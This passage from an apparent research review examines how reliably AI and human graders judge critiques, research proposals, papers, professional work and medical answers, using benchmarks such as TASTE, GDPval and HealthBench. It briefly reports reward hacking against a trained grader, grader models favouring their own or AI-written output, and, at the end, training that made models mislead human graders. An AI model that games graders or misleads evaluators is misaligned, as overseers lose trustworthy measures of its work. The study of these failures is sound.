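In training, the researchers rewarded the model for spreading its probability in a bell curve around the expert's score. If they had rewarded it only for getting the average right, the model could have matched a middling score by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. They repeated the experiment with five different splits of the critiques into training and test sets. In all five, the trained model ranked unseen critiques better than the original model did. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

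Most of the gain came from critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless, with a score of 0.1 or less. In one test set, the results for these critiques were:

| Author of the critique | Critiques | Mean score before training | Scored 0.9 or above before training | Scored 0.9 or above after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

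The untrained model was lenient towards both groups, since even the worthless human-written critiques averaged 0.62. Lowering every score by the same amount could also have eliminated the scores of 0.9 and above, but it would not have changed the order of the critiques. The lower ranking error therefore shows that training also made the model better at telling good critiques from bad ones.

The gap between 29% and 10% may exaggerate how much the model favours machine-written text. Grader models had filtered the model-written critiques, so the worthless ones that remained were more likely to be overrated by models. This selection was fairly weak, and it didn't target Qwen 3.6-27B in particular.

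The researchers rewrote the critiques to test whether the model had merely memorised features of the wording. The trained model kept its advantage, and its ratings hardly changed. But the untrained model's ratings hardly changed either, so its leniency didn't depend on exact wording. Both models could still be responding to features that a rewrite can preserve, such as a confident tone or a familiar type of objection.

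Results were less consistent on Mandarin translations, where the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five test sets. Longer training seemed to help. On one split of the data, increasing the passes through the training set from three to twelve reduced the ranking error from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin. That run used only 262 training critiques, so a few hundred expert ratings can improve a grader considerably. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning Cooper's preferences. Comparing its scores with other experts' ratings of the test critiques could show whether this happened.

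The obvious next use for such a grader is to reward models for writing better arguments during training. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* warns that reward hacking would probably be a major problem, with models learning to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. Nobody wrote the test critiques to fool the trained grader. None of the 100 worthless critiques scored 0.9 or above, but even for critiques like these, the true rate could be up to about 3%. A model in training would write many thousands of critiques, and each one that fooled the grader would earn a high reward.

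## Research proposals and papers

A research proposal is harder to grade than a critique of an existing argument, because its value depends partly on results that nobody has yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether experienced researchers agree on which AI safety proposals are better, and whether language models can predict their preferences.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

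Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored Claude's proposals from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant an idea a research trainee might suggest over lunch, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. For each question, the scorers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

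Four researchers first scored each proposal alone, with 90 minutes for every 15 proposals. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed those proposals for an hour and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's scores with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion. In the LMCA test, by contrast, all the raters discussed the critiques together, so their agreement could partly reflect group pressure.

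The researchers gave few high scores. Of their 1,071 scores, 86% were 3 or lower and only 2% were 5. They also disagreed about which proposals deserved the high scores. Before discussion, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, not counting ties. Guessing would give 50%, so the kappa is about 0.06.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements from the discussion transcripts by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An hour's conversation is less likely to settle these last two kinds of disagreement than to correct a misreading.

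### What each filter discards

Baig and colleagues kept only some of the preferences, to get labels that other researchers would share. The table shows agreement between researchers from different pairs on proposals written for the same question.

| Preferences included | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 70 | 59% |
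| All, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 18 | 83% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only where a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, which was true of 58 comparisons, about a fifth of the total. Agreement in those was 68%, with a margin of error of at least 12 points, so the increase from 59% could be chance. There is some evidence that discussion helped by more than cancelling out random errors. Averaging should also cancel them, but averaging confident scores from before the discussion with the partner's scores gave 57% agreement.

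Requiring a two-point gap removed pairs that the researcher considered similar in quality. This left too few pairs for a benchmark, so Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions, as long as the same researcher had scored both with strong confidence. That gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They therefore limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Only 50 of the 135 proposals appear in the final benchmark.

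It was hard to estimate how well people would do on these pairs, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore took one score for each proposal, sometimes from two different people. On the 85 pairs without a tie, the resulting preferences matched the labels 77% of the time. This method probably understates agreement, since a strict researcher may have scored the better proposal and a generous one the worse. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The 77% figure also depends on which pairs the ten-appearance limit removes, and other ways of choosing them gave between 70% and 82%.

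The 77% and 83% figures don't measure how well researchers agree about proposals in general, because the filters removed cases in which a researcher was unsure or saw little difference. In the unfiltered data, agreement was close to chance. Close cases are common, since two scores picked at random from the full set differ by two points or more only about a quarter of the time. A funder who has already rejected the weak proposals will mostly face close choices, which the benchmark leaves out.

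The filters also left the labels unevenly distributed among the ten researchers. One supplied 38 of the 92 labels, another supplied 27, and four supplied none. A model's score on TASTE therefore depends heavily on how well it predicts those two researchers' judgments.

In a side experiment without filters such as confidence ratings or discussion, researchers chose between AI-written proposals and paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. Raters choosing at random would have produced the same result, so the even split is not evidence that the AI's proposals were as good as people's.

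### How well models predicted the researchers

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so of these five, only Fable 5's is distinguishable from guessing, and only narrowly. Even that overstates the evidence, because Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed on 92 independent pairs, the highest score would have been about 60% on average.

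Some evidence suggests Fable 5's result was more than luck. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. However, both tests used the same 92 pairs. The ranking of models also changed with the instructions. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own.

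On the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69% and the researchers scored 76%. The margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have been as good as the researchers on these pairs. But it scored 69% when it could see the research questions, and only 61% when it couldn't.

On the 18 pairs written for the same question, Fable 5 scored only 31% with the question visible. Graders were supposed to judge the quality of the idea, not how well it answered the question, but models often chose the idea that answered the question better. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points. Models did not always apply the stricter rubric for proofs either.

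The models may also have weighed the criteria differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and, separately, which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated closely with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own (close to zero). The models could apparently recognise novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it little weight in their overall preferences.

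A grader model could probably agree with the labels more often than the 77% estimated for people. If the labels and the other researchers' preferences are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each is right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect grader would then agree with about 87% of the labels.

### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers of a finished paper have more evidence than reviewers of a proposal, because they can read the results. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested how consistent its reviewing is by sending about 10% of submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees. Each committee had its own reviewers and its own area chair, a senior researcher who recommends a decision. In 2021, the committees didn't know that a second copy of the paper existed.

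*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analysed the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported the second.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed about acceptance | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
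| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but mostly because they rejected most papers. Kappa was only about 0.3 in both years. The 2021 agreement rate is slightly inflated because it includes 118 papers that were withdrawn after the first reviews and counted as agreements. Without those papers, the committees agreed on 73%.

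The two committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation at the conference and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The other committee rejected 26 of those 54 selections, which is about the same share as it rejected among all accepted papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary.

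Some of this disagreement is harmless. The organisers showed area chairs and their seniors the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, the chairs called the paper a borderline case, and in only 7% they said the other committee had been right. In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof.

Differences in leniency explain little of the inconsistency. Cortes and Lawrence found that about 46% of the variance in the 2014 scores was common to reviewers, 9% came from each reviewer's general leniency, and 46% was specific to one reviewer's opinion of one paper. The organisers corrected for leniency, but this did not remove the differences in opinion about individual papers.

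The average scores from two committees correlated at 0.55. Averaging three reviewers' scores would have produced a correlation of about 0.75 if their opinions were independent. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the papers had seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the accepted papers' scores span a narrow range, which weakens the correlation. But the result fits the committees' failure to agree on the best work.

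Conference decisions can serve as reference labels for testing whether a grader model recognises weak papers. But they show little about whether it can tell excellent papers from decent ones, because another committee would have chosen different papers as excellent.

### Model reviewers' scores

Many models rate papers more generously than people do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B rated papers from three conferences 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did. GPT-5.4 rated papers from two of those conferences about half a point lower than people did.

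*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) calculated that 95.8% of rejected papers would have counted as acceptable if model ratings had decided. This figure exaggerates the effect of the models' leniency because the pass mark was low. It was a human score that at least 95% of accepted papers exceeded, so many rejected papers would have passed on their human ratings too.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave three newer models 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third chosen for talks. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones:

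| Reviewer | Median, rejected | Median, poster | Median, talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Human average | 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

Gemini's typical rating for rejected papers was the same as the other two models' typical rating for accepted papers. A conference that used several models as reviewers would have to correct for this difference, or whether a paper was accepted would depend on which model reviewed it.

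The human reviewers rated talks significantly higher than posters, but none of the models did. This is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the human ratings helped determine which papers became talks and so were bound to match the decisions. The NeurIPS results suggest that a second set of human reviewers might have done little better than the models.

AI may have written some of the reviews treated as human. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) cites research finding that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews involved a language model, and that those reviews tended to give higher scores. Such reviews are weaker reference labels for testing grader models.

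Model reviewers may also favour papers that models wrote. In simulations in *LLM-REVal* (2025), every reviewer model gave AI-written papers higher average scores than human-written ones. This bias would matter most to developers who use model reviews to judge AI research.

### Whether model reviewers notice flaws

A model can rank papers sensibly without checking their reasoning, because good papers also tend to be better written. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) separated reasoning from writing quality by having a model make small edits to nearly 150 published papers on AI and language processing. The edits broke the link between a paper's results and its claims. One changed a claim that a system outperformed certain kinds of model to a claim that it outperformed "all existing models". Another lowered a score in a table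 from 0.907 to 0.807, so that the results no longer supported the conclusion.

Various automatic reviewers then reviewed the original and altered versions. Noticing the flaws should have made their reviews more negative, with more comments on soundness and lower scores, but the flaws had no significant effect on any of these. Some of the edits were subtle enough that a busy human reviewer might have missed them too, and the models are now more than a year old. But a later audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), also found that model reviewers missed errors and inflated scores. The models also described figures that the researchers had not given them. When the researchers supplied the figures, scores went up slightly and the models caught fewer errors.

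Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models listed missing comparisons with other methods as a weakness more often than people did. This finding and the results on planted flaws fit the pattern in proofs, where graders seemed to spot a missing step more easily than a false one.

Evidence from finance is more favourable. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers presented at two finance meetings in 2024 and checked which ones the top three finance journals published over the next two years. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of those journals, after adjusting for the authors' reputation. The model's judgments of correctness and writing quality predicted publication, but its judgments of originality and significance did not. The same was true of GPT-5.

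Lu and colleagues conclude that models can judge whether research is correct but not whether it is important. The planted flaws are a reason to doubt that models can judge correctness. A model's correctness ratings could predict publication even if the model missed the errors, since careful researchers may also write papers that look careful. The conclusion about importance is also uncertain, because people may not agree about importance enough for publication decisions to be a good test of it.

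### A trial with 22,977 papers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest live trial of AI reviewing, at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Their system wrote a clearly labelled review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. The system examined evaluation methods, correctness and significance in separate stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and human reviewers still read every paper.

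The organisers received 5,834 survey responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among the reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI had found a problem a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would have caught. Only 14% said the AI had changed their evaluation of the paper.

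These opinions come from people who chose to respond. Authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers and chairs did, perhaps because criticism was easier to accept from a reviewer that couldn't recommend rejection. Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers and found that their system detected more of them than a model that was just asked for a review. The procedure may therefore matter as much as the model, as it did when graders of olympiad proofs could reason before marking.

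Models can also comment on a person's review instead of replacing it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a trial in which 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and in a blind comparison people found them more informative than unrevised ones.

### Authors who had already answered the question

Developers sometimes submit an AI system's papers to a conference to show that the system can do research. One acceptance is weak evidence, because the developer may not mention the rejections. If ten weak papers each have a 15% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is about 80%.

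Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different kind of reviewer: researchers who had spent months on the same question themselves. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if for a conference. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have copied their answers from the web.

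Reviewers rejected both agent-written papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got 2 and the tabular data paper got 1. The agents had done all the engineering, but the reviewers found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. In the tabular data paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

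The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias is unlikely to explain both rejections, because the scores were so low and the objections so specific, but it could matter for a better paper. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed.

The agents also had other models review their drafts. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

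Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model may reject everything, so its repeated rejections may not show that it is a good judge of research. Both papers were bad, so the experiment tested only the true negative rate (q0). To estimate the true positive rate (q1), researchers could give the same reviewer the original authors' papers, with the names removed, and see whether it accepts any.

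## Professional work and medical answers close to expert level

When a model's work is much worse than an expert's, almost any competent grader can tell which is better. As the model catches up, experts disagree more often about which work is better. A grader's agreement with the experts can then fall even if its judgment is as good as before. Models have reached this stage on two OpenAI benchmarks, one for professional work and one for medical answers.

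### Blind comparisons of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, including software developers and audio technicians. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, and a task took a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. A first comparison took an average of 109 minutes. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

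The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The win rates of OpenAI's models ranged from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

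Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, excluding 12 tasks it couldn't handle reliably.

The difference in accuracy is larger than this five-point gap in agreement. If experts are equally accurate and make independent errors, each must be right about 82% of the time to agree 71% of the time. An automated grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time is right about 74% of the time.

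Neither agreement figure is corrected for chance. For the four OpenAI models with published win rates, a program that always preferred the professional's work would agree with the experts about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. This comparison is rough because the published agreement figures also cover three other companies' models. Still, 66% agreement alone is not evidence that the automated grader can judge professional work.

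Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models, which could happen even if the graders judged every model equally well. If two graders each picked GPT-4o's work at random at its win rate of 12.5%, they would agree 78% of the time, ignoring ties. At GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, they would agree 52% of the time.

The automated grader agreed less with the experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own answers. But the agreement formula ignores the direction of an error, so low agreement could also mean the grader was too harsh on these models. Comparing the win rates that the grader and the experts gave each company's models would show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh.

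A win rate counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous mistake as the same loss. Other experts re-examined some of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better after all. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including 3% catastrophic, and acceptable but weaker than the professional's in most of the rest.

Models have since overtaken the professionals in these comparisons. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks to compare models with one another. In November 2026 its top three models had Elo ratings of 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. The gaps are smaller than the margins of error, so the ratings don't establish an order among the three, and even a ten-point lead gives an expected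 win rate of only 51%. The leaderboard page doesn't identify the judges. If they are models, they may share the automated grader's weaknesses.

### How physicians built and tested HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for grading replies to each one, 48,562 in total according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. GPT-4.1 marks whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains.

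Suppose a conversation has criteria worth 8, 5 and 2 points and one worth −6. The maximum is 15 points. A reply that meets the first two criteria but also makes the mistake described in the last one earns 8 + 5 − 6 = 7 points, or 47%.

To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these 60,896 judgments, which cover 29,511 reply-criterion pairs. Usually two physicians judged each pair. They marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of judgments and disagreed on 22.5% of pairs, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36.

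OpenAI compared the verdicts using macro F1. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", F1 combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44, because it would never identify an unmet criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme.

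Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's score to the physicians' disagreement with one another, which limits how closely any grader can agree with them. But as with ratings of philosophical critiques, that limit can be higher than the experts' agreement with one another, so GPT-4.1 may not have reached it.

Correcting for physicians' general leniency would hardly help, since differences in it accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of this remainder was real disagreement and how much was inconsistency.

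Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant information, compared with 13.4% of cases in which medicine itself is uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Adding the missing information should therefore reduce disagreement, though these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) compared five grader models with the physicians while testing a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The table covers criteria on which the physicians agreed. The last column is q1 + q0 − 1, calculated from Ren's figures.

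| Grader | Agreement | Met criteria accepted (q1) | Unmet criteria rejected (q0) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.41 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.52 |

The two graders with the highest agreement discriminated worst. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b discriminated equally well, although GPT-5 was much stricter. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because the share of criteria it marked as met was closest to the physicians' and because other researchers can run it.

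### When models outscored physicians

OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies, with and without a model's reply to start from. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve replies from September 2024 models by editing them, and physicians working alone scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' own.

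Physicians may have corrected errors that no criterion covers, which would leave the score unchanged. An edit raises the score only if it meets a criterion that the reply had missed or removes a mistake that carries a penalty. Physicians also don't normally write long chat replies, so the format favours the models.

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases from clinicians' work. Physicians wrote about a third of the examples to expose weaknesses in models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The score is adjusted for length because automated graders can favour longer replies.

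GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports scores of 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 36.1 for Grok 4.2, and notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. The harder cases left models plenty of room to improve but don't show whether the criteria cover everything a good clinician would notice.

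*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, excludes any automated grader that gives the same verdict on less than 90% of items across three gradings. When a grader and a tested model come from the same developer, the paper also reports the model's rank under a second grader. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.51, but their overall scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is the maximum. A difference of a few points between two models on a handful of cases is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

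### Why scores bunch at the top

The scale may have too few points at the top. On a five-point scale, a grader who considers two answers excellent has to give both a 5, even if one is clearly better. Adding points to the scale helps only if the grader can see the difference between the answers.

Easy tasks have the same effect, because several models may deserve full marks. A hard task can also have easy criteria. Suppose a medical question has ten criteria of equal weight and every answer meets the same eight. All scores then fall between 80% and 100%, and only the other two criteria distinguish the answers. The eight may still be worth keeping as safety checks, but they raise scores and narrow the gaps between models.

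Finally, graders may miss the errors that remain. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to complete the GDPval tasks that experts graded, while graders took an average of 109 minutes to make a first comparison. In that time, an expert can check the structure and the main figures but probably can't redo every calculation. As models stop making obvious mistakes, a larger share of their errors will be detectable only with a full check.

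Researchers can narrow down why answers get top scores by planting realistic errors in them. If the scores fall, the grader can catch at least those errors using the criteria, and the original answers may have deserved their marks. If the scores stay the same, researchers can ask the grader directly whether the answer contains an error. If the grader then finds it, the criteria probably didn't cover it. Otherwise, the grader needs more time, better tools or more expertise.

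### How a narrower range lowers correlation

When work becomes more similar in quality, a grader's correlation with true quality falls even if the grader makes errors of the same size as before. Psychologists call this range restriction. If r is the original correlation and the spread of quality shrinks to a fraction u of its former size, the new correlation is

r_new = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With a correlation of 0.80, quality accounts for 0.80² = 64% of the variance in the grader's scores and error for the other 36%. If the spread of quality shrinks to 40% of its former size, the variance due to quality shrinks to 0.4² = 16% of its former size, or from 0.64 to 0.10. The error variance is still 0.36, so

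r_new = (0.80 × 0.40) / √(0.36 + 0.10) = 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47

Suppose the standard deviation of the work's quality falls from 10 marks to 4, while the standard deviation of the grader's errors stays at 7.5. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the grader would put two randomly chosen pieces of work in the right order 80% of the time before the change and 66% after it.

Noise in the reference labels makes the drop larger. If an expert and a grader make equally large, independent errors and their scores correlate at 0.80, the same change lowers the correlation to 0.39.

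A falling correlation therefore doesn't show that a grader has become worse. Researchers should also check how many marks its scores are off by. If these errors have grown, the newer work is harder to grade, but if they are unchanged, the narrower range can explain the drop. This check fails when scores reach the top of the scale, because a grader that gives everything full marks will make only small errors on work that nearly deserves them.

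### Near-ceiling scores for business decisions

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recommend what to do in business scenarios, such as whether to launch an AI companion that users become emotionally dependent on. Sixteen managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated its decisions in ten scenarios, scoring each from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

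| Criterion | Managers' average | Claude's average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification quality | 4.45 | 3.30 | 0.92 |
| Constraint adherence | 4.66 | 3.20 | 0.90 |
| Agreement with the decision | 4.59 | 3.50 | 0.70 |
| Actionability | 4.61 | 4.10 | 0.53 |

The correlation for actionability was not statistically significant. Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute this to range restriction, since both the managers and Claude gave nearly top marks. High averages can't fully explain the result, because the managers' average was even higher for constraint adherence, where the correlation was 0.90. Range restriction depends on how much the scores vary, and Claude's higher average for actionability may have left its scores less room to vary. With only ten scenarios, the difference between the two correlations could also be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for actionability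 runs from about −0.15 to 0.87.

The managers hardly agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.16 between pairs of managers. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the managers' average. Comparing these two figures favours Claude, because a single manager's scores would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of 16 others, but Claude's correlation was still higher than that. Claude's scores were about one point lower than the managers'.

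The ceiling also limits what the researchers can conclude about actionability, because those scores had the least room to rise. When the researchers removed ambiguities from the instructions, Claude's average score for constraint adherence rose from 3.15 to 4.53, while actionability didn't change significantly. They conclude that a recommendation looks equally practical whether or not the manager has clarified the problem.

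### Comparing the remedies

Harder items widen the range of quality again when tasks are too easy. But they can make the reference labels less reliable, because experts also find hard cases difficult. Choosing items that one model failed also puts that model at a disadvantage, since some of its failures will have been bad luck that other models didn't share.

Forced choice keeps scores from bunching at the top of a rating scale, but graders still have to see a difference between the responses. It also needs many comparisons when models are close. If one model wins 51% of the time, it takes about 9,600 independent comparisons to bring the margin of error down to its one-point lead over 50%. GDPval had 1,980 comparisons for each model, with nine for each task. A model's win rate against the professionals also can't go above 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the professionals'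 work with work from increasingly strong models, but a win would then no longer show that a model is better than a person.

More detailed criteria help if some answers fail them. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria for each case, about three times as many as HealthBench. GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, fewer than either of two expert groups did. Training a small model on physicians' verdicts raised its macro F1 from 0.78 to 0.84 against one group's verdicts and from 0.77 to 0.81 against the other's. Developers also have to test the grader on each kind of criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five grader models reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

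Scoring the worst of several answers exposes rare errors. Suppose one model makes a serious error in 2% of its answers and another in 5%. If each model answers every question once, a perfect grader passes 98% of the first model's answers and 95% of the second's. If each model answers every question 16 times and passes only when all 16 answers are free of serious errors, the pass rates fall to 72% and 44%, assuming independent errors. The gap would be smaller if both models' errors were concentrated on a few difficult questions.

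The method also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader catches every serious error but rejects 5% of sound answers, the pass rates fall to 32% and 19%. If it accepts every sound answer but catches only a quarter of the errors, the rates rise to 92% and 82%. Developers who score the worst answer therefore need to know both error rates or have an expert check the answers that decide the result.

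## Graders who defer to fluent answers and to machine advice

An expert can catch a grader model's mistakes only by reaching an independent verdict. A grader who defers accepts the verdict of a source that seems to know better, without checking the reasoning. That source may be an author whose answer sounds fluent and sure, a model that advises the grader, or the other graders on a panel. The source is often right, but a verdict copied from it adds no new information.

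### How training made wrong answers more convincing

When developers train a model on human feedback, they usually reward it using a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes models more accurate or only more convincing. They had people grade responses that a model gave before and after training to questions with known answers.

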